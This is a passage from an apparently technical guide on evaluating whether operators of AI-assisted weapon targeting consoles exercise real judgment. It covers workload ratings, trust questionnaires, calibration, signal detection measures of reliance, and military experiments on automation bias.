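High workload at the moment of approval is evidence that the operator did not weigh the decision, as is a very short time limit. The operator may have known the facts and the rules but had no capacity to put them together. The evidence is strongest when the load came from other tasks, such as handling the radio or watching other feeds. Load from the decision itself may instead be a sign of careful weighing, because an operator who thinks hard about whether an object is a gun or a pipe will also report high mental demand and effort.

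Testers can separate these by adding work unrelated to the engagement. Suppose 20 operators see the truck and minibus while watching one feed, and 20 similar operators see the same scene while watching six. If 16 of the first group refuse the strike but only 9 of the second do, the extra feeds probably caused some of the wrongful approvals. The observed difference is 35 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 63. Everything else about the engagement must stay the same. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) found poorer results in simulated rescues with eight drones than with four, but the eight-drone missions also covered nearly twice the area, which may explain some of the difference.

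Low workload ratings are harder to interpret. An operator might give a rating of 20 because the truck was obviously hostile and the road empty, or because they had stopped checking and now pressed "approve" whenever a box appeared. Cain notes that people who are monitoring may also report low workload while finding it difficult to stay attentive. If ratings fall from 60 to 35 with a new aid, this may mean that the aid does the tedious searching, or that operators no longer look at the road.

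Comparing workload ratings for easy and difficult cases can help show whether an operator is checking or approving by reflex. An operator who is checking should find an unclear object at dusk more work than a tank in daylight, and might rate the first at 60 and the second at 20. One who approves by reflex has little reason to rate them differently. The cases must look equally routine at first glance and carry the same confidence figure, so that only an operator who examines the video can tell which is difficult. An expert might find both cases easy, so if an operator rates them about the same, testers should look at the screen recording and at how that operator handled planted errors.

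## Measuring trust with questionnaires

Operators who report an easy mission may trust the aid so much that they no longer check it. The simplest way to measure that trust is to ask them. Their answers describe an attitude, which may not match what they do. In one experiment described below, people's final trust scores did not correlate with how much they relied on the aid.

### What the questionnaires ask

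The most widely used trust questionnaire is a set of 12 statements that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Testers reverse the distrust ratings by subtracting them from 8, then average all 12.

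Suppose an operator at the truck console rates the distrust statements 2, 3, 2, 4 and 2, and the trust statements 5, 5, 4, 5, 6, 5 and 5. The reversed distrust ratings add up to 27 and the trust ratings to 35, so the score is 62 ÷ 12, or about 5.2. A tester who forgot to reverse the distrust ratings would get 4.0.

For US defence testing, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed a shorter questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). In 2020, Wojton, Porter and colleagues tested it on military-affiliated and civilian samples. They found that it measures both how well people think they understand the system and how well they think it performs. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) lists all nine statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. The ratings below are invented.

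| Part | Statement | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | I understand what the system should do. | 7 |
| Understanding | I understand the system's limitations. | 6 |
| Understanding | I understand the system's capabilities. | 6 |
| Understanding | I understand how the system executes tasks. | 5 |
| Performance | The system helps me achieve my goals. | 5 |
| Performance | The system performs consistently. | 6 |
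| Performance | The system performs the way it should. | 5 |
| Performance | I feel comfortable relying on the information that the system provided. | 5 |
| Performance | I am rarely surprised by how the system responds. | 4 |

This operator averages 6.0 for understanding and 5.0 for performance. The understanding score, like a self-rating of awareness, is only the operator's opinion, so testers should also ask factual questions about the aid's limits.

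A single question, such as "How much do you trust the aid right now?", takes a few seconds to answer, so it suits repeated use during a mission. The three-statement version of the Jian scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a compromise between a single question and a full questionnaire. People use it to report whether they are confident in the aid, find it reliable and can trust it. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* bases the choice of measure on how quickly trust is likely to change and how often people interact with the system. By that standard, an operator who sees a red box every two minutes needs to give short, frequent ratings, whereas a commander who authorises one mission a day could fill in a full questionnaire each time.

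### When to ask, and what a change means

Before training, operators can only report what they expect of the aid, perhaps from rumours or other software they have used, but their answers are a useful baseline. A second questionnaire after training shows how the instructors' account of the aid changed those expectations, and a third after the missions adds the effect of using it.

During a mission, testers can collect trust ratings as they do workload ratings, after randomly selected engagements and before the operator learns the result. They should measure responses to planted errors in operators who are not giving trust ratings, because a question about trust, like a freeze probe, may prompt people to check more labels.

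Trust in an automated aid can fall even when the aid hasn't changed. Porter and Fealing had 294 people, recruited online, sort live cartridges from empty casings with an aid that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. They filled in TOAST before training and after each of two rounds. In the first round, they could let the aid decide or take over on each item. In the second, they had to choose in advance who would sort the next four items, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for an error.

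After the first round, trust in the 60% helper had fallen and trust in the 90% helper had stayed about the same, as one would hope. After the second, trust in both had fallen by similar amounts. The penalties, the loss of case-by-case choice or more time with the helper may have caused this. Porter and Fealing suggest further rounds to separate these explanations. In a weapon trial, a fall in trust between the simulator and the live range could come from the higher stakes rather than the aid's performance.

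Ratings after individual decisions are also sensitive to luck. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory task with an automated adviser and rated their trust after each. Their ratings showed outcome bias, the tendency to judge advice by how things turned out. They also showed a contrast effect, meaning that people judged the adviser by comparison, probably with their own performance. An operator who learns that a strike killed civilians may lose trust in an aid even if it performed as its designers promised.

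Small changes in one person's score may be random error. Suppose scores on the Jian scale have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.1 points and a reliability of 0.94, the figure in the 2025 validation. A person's score would then have to change by about 0.75 points before random error became an unlikely explanation. The threshold is probably higher, because the 0.94 reflects how well the statements agree with one another on a single occasion, not how stable the answers are from day to day.

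### Weaknesses in the questionnaires

The Jian scale became standard without much testing. In the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), expert reviewers point out that the scale's developers tested individual words, then turned them into statements by a process they didn't report. The developers may never have tested the statements, and they reported no test of validity.

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that the original scale is also skewed toward positive ratings, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. One possible cause is that the scale has more trust statements than distrust statements, so someone who gives 6 to all 12 scores 4.3, above the midpoint of 4. The same person would score 6.0 on TOAST, which has no unfavourable statements. This bias matters more for a claim such as "operators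 trust the aid" than for a comparison of two consoles with the same questionnaire, where it probably raises both scores.

Another problem is that the Jian scale seems to measure two attitudes. In a preregistered experiment with 1,485 people, *To trust or distrust AI* (2025) found that trust and distrust were separate factors, not opposite ends of one scale. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, reached the same conclusion from 503 completed questionnaires in six US Army studies. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* acknowledges that the split could partly be an artefact of wording five statements negatively.

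A single average can hide the difference between trust and distrust. An operator who averages 6 on the trust statements and 5 on the distrust statements scores 4.75 overall, and so does one who averages 4 on trust and 2.2 on distrust. The first thinks the aid is very good but rather dangerous, while the second has no strong opinion. In one of the Army studies, in which 20 people used a target-recognition aid, ratings on the trust statements consistently tracked how reliable people thought the aid was, but ratings on the distrust statements did so in only one of four conditions. Testers should report the two averages separately.

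More recent validation is encouraging but somewhat removed from weapon trials. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested the full scale and the short version on people who read descriptions of AI systems, such as a self-driving car, that performed well or badly. Scores on both versions were clearly higher for the better systems and predicted whether people said they would use them. But nobody used a system, and people who have just said they trust something are likely to say they would use it.

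*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering parts of a validated survey can easily undermine its validity, so a team that drops statements or rewrites them for a drone can't simply cite the original evidence. Repetition is another risk. One of the Army studies gave its questionnaire up to 22 times. When Wright and colleagues cleaned the data, they removed forms completed in less than six seconds and forms with the same answer to all 12 statements, which would rate the system as equally deceptive and reliable.

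### Armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson

In 2020, a US Army platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried out armed, uncrewed robotic combat vehicles, which soldiers commanded from inside a modified armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the results. Eight soldiers served as operators and gunners for the robotic vehicles, and four more crewed the control vehicles. They trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

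Four robotic-vehicle crews took part in live-fire gunnery. Evaluators scored each engagement out of 100, largely on timing, and 70 was enough to qualify.

| Crew | Qualifying engagements | Total out of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 7 | 689 |
| 6 | 7 of 7 | 685 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 600 |
| 7 | 3 of 7 | 299 |

(The paper lists 684 for crew 3, but that crew's scores add up to 689.) The crews qualified in 23 of 28 engagements. The least experienced crew had four of the five failures and was slow to find and engage targets.

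The soldiers also rated from 0 to 100 their trust in the systems meant to give them awareness of their surroundings, such as 360-degree cameras. The robotic-vehicle operators averaged 25.9 and their gunners 50.6. In the control vehicles, operators averaged 52.3 and gunners 42.9. A separate question asked how trustworthy the robotic vehicle was on a scale from 1 to 7. Its operators averaged 1.57 and its gunners 3.50.

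Operators' trust ratings for the awareness systems averaged about 26, half the gunners' average, but they varied so widely that the gap may not reflect a real difference between the two positions. Their standard deviation was 32.6, larger than their average. Four ratings of 5, 8, 16 and 75 would give almost exactly these figures, though none of them is close to 26. If four operators and four gunners each answered once, gunners could plausibly trust the systems anywhere from 85 points more than operators to 35 points less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 25 points with this much spread, the Army would need about 32 people in each position.

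The number of answers isn't clear either. Operators gave the robotic vehicle's intelligence an average rating of 2.14, which can't be the average of four whole-number ratings. The averages fit seven answers from operators and six from gunners, so some of the eight soldiers probably answered more than once or changed positions, and the answers aren't all independent.

The soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology even after substantial training, so their good gunnery scores don't show that they worked well with the automation. The scores alone would not have revealed this, and evaluators who reported only the trust ratings might have recommended persuading soldiers to trust the systems more.

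The after-action reviews, in which the soldiers discussed what had happened, suggested other remedies, mostly fixes to the equipment. Soldiers worried about safety and reliability, and the systems didn't always make it clear when or why something had failed. The displays had faults, and the vehicle's speed was limited when it drove itself. Brewer and colleagues also noticed that gunners rated the self-driving function poorly although they hadn't used it. Operators may have passed their opinion on to the gunners, so even ratings from different people may not have been independent.

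Interviews can be just as useful when trust is high, because designers can't learn from a score of 6 out of 7 which features to keep. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots about software that takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilots trusted the software mainly because it rarely stepped in when they didn't need it. They also liked two arrows on the display that showed when it was about to act.

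### CaTE and a trust survey for weapons

General questionnaires don't cover friendly fire or whether a robot will give away a soldier's position. In 2023, the Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), partly to fill such gaps. According to the university's *SEI and DOD center to ensure trustworthiness in AI systems*, there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI.

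An Army laboratory in New Jersey developed a survey for AI-enabled weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers at six events; an earlier abstract reported "over 80". The events included a tabletop wargame, a virtual environment, mock battles and live fire, and the weapons were mainly armed drones and four-legged robots. At the mock battles, soldiers filled in the survey before and after training, after platoon missions and after company missions.

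The survey mixes ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false questions and short written answers. It asks soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as staying concealed, providing covering fire, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out kill orders without close supervision. The researchers haven't published the full list of questions, so other teams can't yet use or check the survey.

They haven't validated it either. They analysed which answers tended to go together, using data from three of the events, and found four groups. One concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another its danger or negligence, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because favourable questions about trust counted negatively towards it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust. They partly blame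 "double-barreled" questions, which ask two things at once. For instance, a soldier who thinks a robot is safe but useless can't sensibly rate the statement "The robot is safe and effective".

*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, presentation, March 2025) lists only the first two groups. This kind of data is also hard to collect. The live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken, and the robot malfunctioned before two of its six soldiers could complete a practice round.

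In April 2025, CaTE published a guidebook by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice on developing and testing autonomous weapons that use machine learning (*CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, 2026). The Army researchers said that future funding would support a full interpretation of their data. No validated version of the survey appears to have followed, and it is unclear whether CaTE was still funding the work in 2026. For now, a trial team could use the survey's topics in interviews, but should use an established questionnaire for its scores.

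### Comparing trust with the aid's reliability

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) distinguishes the trust people develop from the trustworthiness of the technology. A trust score of 6 out of 7 is therefore alarming if the aid is wrong a third of the time, and a score of 2 may mean that operators have recognised that the aid is bad. The soldiers' low trust at Fort Carson may have been reasonable, since the systems were new and kept having technical problems.

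*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) defines calibration as the match between a user's trust and the technology's capabilities. Testers can't calculate calibration from a questionnaire score, because a score such as 5.2 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular reliability. It can be converted to 74% by dividing by 7, or to 70% by taking its position between 1 and 7, but neither percentage is an estimate of how often the aid is right.

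It's better to ask for such an estimate directly: "Out of 100 red boxes at dusk, how many would be correct?" The calibration error is the operator's estimate minus the true figure, so a positive error means the operator overestimates the aid. In the example below, 80% of the red boxes appear in daylight and 20% at dusk.

| Condition | Boxes that are correct | Operator A's estimate | A's error | Operator B's estimate | B's error |
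|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 97% | 90% | −7 | 95% | −2 |
| Dusk | 60% | 90% | +30 | 65% | +5 |
| All boxes | 89.6% | 90% | +0.4 | 89% | −0.6 |

Operator A doesn't know that the aid gets worse at dusk and overestimates it by 30 points then, even though both operators seem almost perfectly calibrated overall. Testers should therefore calculate the error separately for each condition that affects the aid.

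Averaging across operators can hide errors too. If one operator estimates 40% at dusk and another 80%, their errors of −20 and +20 points average to zero. Testers should also report the average absolute error, which is 20 points here.

The wording of the question has to match what the team measured. In an earlier example, an aid that labelled 95% of vehicles correctly was right in only 68% of its red boxes when one vehicle in ten was hostile. An operator who has read "95% accurate" in the manual and gives that figure as the share of red boxes that are correct overestimates the share by 27 points.

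The aid's "true" accuracy is also an estimate. If the aid was right in 30 of 50 test cases at dusk, its accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, so a team couldn't fairly conclude that an operator who says 70% trusts it too much. Operators also see only a few cases. If the true accuracy is 60%, about one operator in six would see the aid get at least eight of its first ten boxes right, and might reasonably estimate 80%. That operator has drawn a sensible conclusion from misleading experience, but is still at risk of approving a wrongful strike. Telling operators the test results for each condition would probably correct this.

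If the console displays the aid's confidence, testers should also ask operators what they think it means. In Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues' *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), 22 soldiers said how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output. The average answers were between 70% and 80%, although the researchers urge caution because so few people took part. A threshold like this offers no protection if the aid is right only half the time when it displays 75% confidence.

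Even a perfect estimate of a system's accuracy may not hold if operators change their behaviour. The F-16 software's designers aimed for a system that would have prevented up to 98% of past crashes of the relevant kind. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect it to save them every time may fly more aggressively. Those past crashes involved pilots without the software, so the 98% figure might not hold for pilots who take extra risks because they have it.

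Like a high awareness score, an accurate estimate of how often the system is wrong does not show that an operator exercises judgment. Operator B knows that about a third of the red boxes at dusk are wrong, but could still approve every one of them.

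## Measuring reliance from what operators do

To find out whether operators act on what they know about the aid's errors, testers have to record how operators respond to it. Most of these records come from the console, so collecting them doesn't interrupt the mission. But they are easy to misread, because the most obvious measure, how often operators agree with the aid, depends heavily on how good the aid is.

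### Six measures and how to log them

| Measure | What testers log | Example from the truck console |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The aid's recommendation and the operator's final decision | The operator approves 95 of 100 red boxes |
| Reversal | One decision before the aid's label appears and another after it | The operator marks a truck as harmless, sees the red box and changes to "hostile" |
| Refusal | Each press of "refuse", with expired recommendations counted separately | The operator refuses three boxes and lets two expire |
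| Time to consent | When the box appeared and when the operator approved | 3.0 seconds |
| Information opened or looked at | Clicks, zooms and gaze before the approval | The operator opens the map |
| Cross-checking | Whether the operator consulted a source that could show the aid was wrong | The operator zooms in on the object on the truck |

Agreement is the easiest of these to calculate and probably the least informative. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, warns that if people can see the truth for themselves, their agreement with an aid will match its accuracy. An operator who identifies every truck correctly without help will agree with a 90% accurate aid 90% of the time and with a 60% accurate aid 60% of the time. If agreement rises from 85% to 92% after a software update, operators may be relying on the aid more, or the aid may have improved while their reliance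 stayed the same.

A reversal is better evidence that the aid influenced the decision, because the operator had already given a different answer. But operators don't normally record a first answer, and having to may make them look harder at the truck. Testers could collect first answers in a separate set of engagements and run the rest as in service.

Cross-checking can be difficult to log because testers must record when operators look at information that doesn't come from the aid. Reading the aid's own confidence figure doesn't count. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, made these checks recordable by having people switch screens. Sixty participants had to keep a simulated swarm of drones level while looking for a person in four photographs, with an aid that announced "Danger" when it detected someone. They could see either the flight display or the photographs,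 and the program recorded the time of every switch. On a weapon console that shows the label and the video together, operators can check the video without pressing a button, so testers need an eye tracker. Hiding the video behind a button would make checking easier to measure but would also discourage it.

### Alarms and silence

An aid can mislead an operator by giving no alert as well as by giving a false one. If it draws no box round an armed truck, the operator may stop watching the road. If it normally warns of civilians, the operator may take the lack of a warning to mean that no civilians are there.

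Many researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and use "reliance" only for relaxing when the aid is silent. The difference matters because people may do one much more than the other. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which participants' acceptance of alarms without checking fell by about 25% when the share of alarms that were correct dropped from 90% to 70%. Their acceptance of silence without checking fell by as much when its accuracy dropped only from 98% to 93%. A trial that plants only false alarms would therefore show little about how operators respond to an aid that misses things. The trial also needs cases where the aid should have drawn a box or given a warning and didn't, and a log of whether the operator acted anyway.

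Schuler also combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing a second task. The more often alarms were correct, the more often people followed them without checking. Above about 70% accuracy, following without checking became more common than checking. For silence, the threshold was about 60%. These thresholds are rough, since the figures on checking came from only three articles for alarms and two for silence. But if they are even approximately right, operators of an aid that is right 90% of the time will approve many of its recommendations unchecked, especially when they have other work to do.

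### A worked example with signal detection theory

Suppose an aid recommends classifying 100 vehicles as hostile, of which 90 are lawful targets and 10 are not. The operator approves 88 of the 90 correct recommendations and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. The operator therefore agrees with the aid 95% of the time but approves 70% of its errors.

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from response bias, whereas measures of agreement combine them. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well the operator tells right recommendations from wrong ones. Response bias, measured by the criterion *c*, is how readily the operator approves recommendations in general. To calculate them, testers convert each approval rate to a *z*-score, its position on a standard bell curve. A rate of 50% has a *z*-score of 0, and higher rates have positive scores.

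- Right recommendations: 88 ÷ 90 = 97.8%, so *z* = 2.01.
- Wrong recommendations: 7 ÷ 10 = 70%, so *z* = 0.52.
- Sensitivity: *d′* = 2.01 − 0.52 ≈ 1.5.
- Criterion: *c* = −(2.01 + 0.52) ÷ 2 ≈ −1.3.

A sensitivity of 0 means the operator can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so 1.5 shows a fair ability to tell them apart. A criterion of 0 means no bias, and −1.3 is a strong bias towards approval. The operator can often see the difference but still approves most of the wrong recommendations.

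The table compares this operator with three others who see the same 100 recommendations.

| Operator | Right ones approved (of 90) | Wrong ones approved (of 10) | Agreement | Correct decisions | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator above | 88 | 7 | 95% | 91 | 1.5 | −1.3 |
| A more cautious operator | 80 | 1 | 81% | 89 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 81 | 9 | 90% | 82 | 0 | −1.3 |
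| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 100% | 90 | Not defined | Not defined |

The cautious operator is the best at telling the aid's correct boxes from its wrong ones, but makes fewer correct decisions than the operator who approves everything. Real operators might also behave like the one who refuses at random. Schuler describes "probability matching", in which people who know that an aid is right 70% of the time follow it about 70% of the time. If an aid is wrong one time in ten, an operator who refuses one box in ten at random stops only one of the ten errors in 100 boxes, along with nine lawful strikes. These refusals may still look like healthy scepticism.

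For the operator who approves everything, both rates are 100%, which has no *z*-score. A common correction adds half a case to each number of approvals and one to each total. Because there are nine times as many right cases as wrong ones here, the correction would give this operator a sensitivity of about 0.85, even though the operator did not distinguish between them. Testers should always report the four raw counts beside the calculated scores.

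### How much bias is too much

A strong bias towards approval can be appropriate. When 90% of recommendations are right, the operator should lean towards approving unless wrongful strikes are much worse than missed targets. The best criterion is the natural logarithm of (share wrong × harm from a wrongful strike) ÷ (share right × harm from a missed target), divided by *d′*. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the best criterion is ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ 1.5, or about −1.5. By that standard, the operator's criterion of −1.3 is slightly too cautious.

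If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the best criterion is 0. With the same ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, the operator would then approve about 69 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. So whether the operator was too ready to approve depends on how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed target. The office has to choose that value, preferably before it sees the results.

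Ten wrong cases are also too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. If the operator approves 7 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Even if the 97.8% is treated as exact, sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.4. One more wrongful approval would lower the estimate to 1.2, and one fewer would raise it to 1.8. Combining operators gives more wrong cases but, as with any count of planted errors, it can hide an operator who never checks.

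### Do trust ratings predict reliance?

Testers would have less behaviour to measure if trust questionnaires predicted what operators do. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether trust was related to reliance with 24 people in a simulated combat identification task. Participants had to tell friend from foe with no aid, an aid that was 67% reliable and one that was 80% reliable. Du and colleagues explain that the aid was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly, but an "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Wang and colleagues measured reliance by how far people's response bias changed with the aid. People who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but participants' beliefs about how reliable it was did not correlate significantly with their reliance.

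This is some support for measuring trust, but it doesn't show that beliefs are unimportant. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers also told half the participants how reliable the aid was, and those participants relied on it more appropriately. Du and colleagues found that people relied on an aid more appropriately when told how often it was right overall, or how often its alarms and silences were right, than when told what share of real threats it detected.

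*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021), a US Army study, tried to change operators' trust in an aid by changing its accuracy. Twenty-two qualified drone operators flew an hour-long mission in the Army's simulator. While searching a busy civilian area for a high-value target, they also had to check locations where the aid reported armoured personnel carriers. The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the operators and 70% for the others. Neither of two trust questionnaires showed a difference between the groups. The researchers had expected an effect of 1.0 standard deviations and found less than 0.2.

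Operators with the better aid did agree more with two individual statements, that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. The difference in trust was also larger among tired operators, who had come to the simulator after a working day of more than 12 hours. But with dozens of questions, two differences could easily arise by chance, and splitting 22 people by fatigue leaves very small groups. COVID-19 had also kept the Army from recruiting the 34 operators it wanted. With 11 in each group, an observed effect of 0.2 is compatible with a true effect from about −0.6 to 1.0, so the study can't rule out the effect the researchers expected.

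The researchers also recorded how often operators clicked on the aid's suggested targets, but they didn't publish those results, which would have been the most useful. Without them, we can't tell whether operators with the less accurate aid checked more carefully while giving the same trust ratings, or treated both aids alike.

For now, trust ratings are at best a rough guide to behaviour. The link in Wang's experiment is encouraging, but in the experiment mentioned earlier, people's final trust scores did not correlate with their reliance. A team that wants to know how much operators rely on an aid should measure reliance directly.

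### When people follow bad advice

Several experiments have measured reliance directly by giving people advice that was sometimes wrong. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) asked 91 college students whether each of 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Over-reliance on the aid ("misuse") was more common than under-reliance ("disuse"), with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.13, whatever the aid's accuracy.

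Rates like these are easy to confuse with counts. If 0.27 is the share of wrong recommendations that students followed and 0.13 the share of right ones they rejected, a student with the aid that was 90% accurate would wrongly follow it about 6 times in 226 slides and wrongly reject it about 26 times. Students might also have missed some of the soldiers without any aid, so the aid may not have caused every wrong answer that matched its own. To measure how many mistakes an aid causes, a weapon trial needs some operators to judge the same cases without it.

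Reliance was far stronger in two experiments with random advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants a series of eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said whether it had been marked as enemy or ally and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

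| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Robots | Life-size or projected on a screen | Three virtual robots, from humanlike to machinelike |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People also reversed their decision about firing in 61.9% of disagreements with the robot in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. When it agreed with them, they almost always kept their answer.

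People reversed their wrong answers more often than their right ones, at least in the first experiment. If their first answers were as accurate when a disagreement followed as they were overall, the percentages imply that they reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the same tendency in the second experiment, although the percentages from that experiment don't fit it.

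The reversals were also more reasonable than they look. Participants didn't know that the advice was random, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They also had little chance of discovering that it was useless in 12 trials without feedback. If a robot is right 90% of the time, its partner is right 72% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree in about a third of cases. But in about one in six sets of 12 trials they will disagree at least six times, and six is the number expected with a random robot. The experiments do show how far a confident-looking aid can pull people away from correct answers when they are unsure and can't check.

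### The Australian experiments

Cadets in Australia were much less influenced by an equally useless aid. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army Research Centre paper by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports two rounds of experiments from 2024, with 54 and then 27 trainee officers. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away with a remotely controlled weapon. In each of 12 clips, lasting about 20 seconds, a person appeared and eventually produced a rifle or a camera in one series, or a gun or a phone in the other. The cadet moved a crosshair and clicked to shoot, or let the clip run out.

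The researchers varied the object along with the person's clothing or gender, and labelled the clips correctly, incorrectly or not at all. The labels imitated those of "vision AI", software that detects and names objects on a screen. When the first round showed no effect from the labels, the researchers suspected that the scenes were too clear, so they darkened and blurred the clips for the second.

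The labels made no significant difference in either series of clips in either round. Cadets chose correctly in 77.6% of the clear clips and 69.4% of the blurred ones. In the blurred round, they were right 69.4% of the time with correct labels and 72.2% with incorrect ones. The labels may still have had an effect. If every decision was independent, the results of the blurred round are compatible with correct labels making cadets anywhere from about 9 percentage points more accurate to 15 points less accurate than incorrect ones.

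The cadets ignored the labels even though they could not always tell the objects apart themselves. In the series with the rifle and the camera, they chose wrongly in 39% of the clear clips and 51% of the blurred ones, apparently because the camera had an unusual shape.

The paper also reports that in the clear round, cadets were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have fired, and infers that they hesitated to shoot. Its statistical model suggests the opposite. With clear vision and incorrect labels, the modelled chance of a correct decision is 94% for a person in military clothing with a rifle and 32% for the same person with a camera. The reported percentages make more sense if 96.1% of the cadets' decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were correct. In that case, if half the clips showed a harmless object,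 cadets shot at about 42% of the people holding one in the clear round and 53% in the blurred round.

Most cadets felt they had made the right decision even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with blurred clips than with clear ones. They also said the labels influenced them more in the blurred round. For instance, they reported that an incorrect label had negatively affected their decision in 45% of cases, up from 34%. Their choices did not clearly show this increase, which is a good reason not to rely on operators' own accounts of how much an aid influenced them.

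### Why the results differ

Task difficulty probably explains part of the difference between the Australian results and Holbrook's, but how difficult the task felt may matter more. Holbrook's participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. In the first experiment, those who deferred to the robot averaged 49, and those who kept their first answers averaged 66. The cadets made many mistakes but rarely felt unsure, so they had little reason to consult the label. An operator who is confident and wrong may ignore a correct warning for the same reason.

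Being able to check the machine's answer also mattered. In Holbrook's task, the symbol had disappeared, so people could compare the robot's answer only with their memory. The cadets had the person on screen for up to 20 seconds and could see some of the labels' errors themselves. About half the labels were wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting them after the first mistake. Operating a weapon console could resemble either experiment. An operator watching one truck in daylight is more like the cadets, while one who looks up from another feed, sees a red box and has eight seconds to decide is more like Holbrook's participants.

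This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments also differed in their participants, their advice and how they presented it. An older infantry experiment, Kogler (2003), *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, varied both difficulty and accuracy. It tested a combat identification aid on the M16A2 rifle at 100% and 60% reliability and at several levels of visibility. The effect of the aid's reliability on how many friendly targets people shot at depended on visibility. A team that tests an aid only in good light therefore can't assume that operators will rely on it as much in smoke or at dusk.

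Military training might also reduce reliance on bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most cases, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. The cadets changed 14% of their answers and the public 23%. The advice contradicted participants about half the time. If they changed their answers only in those cases, cadets did so in about 28% of disagreements and the public in about 46%.

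Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. But the cadets were much better at the task, answering 77% of practice questions correctly compared with 52% for the public. With two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice. The overall rate of switching also combines switches to right advice with switches to wrong advice. A fairer test would compare cadets with members of the public who were equally good at identifying aircraft, and count the two kinds of switch separately.

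The experiment gives another reason not to infer reliance from questionnaires. Average trust in AI was 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the public changed its answers much more often. However, the trust questions were about AI in general, and the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

### What each behaviour shows about judgment

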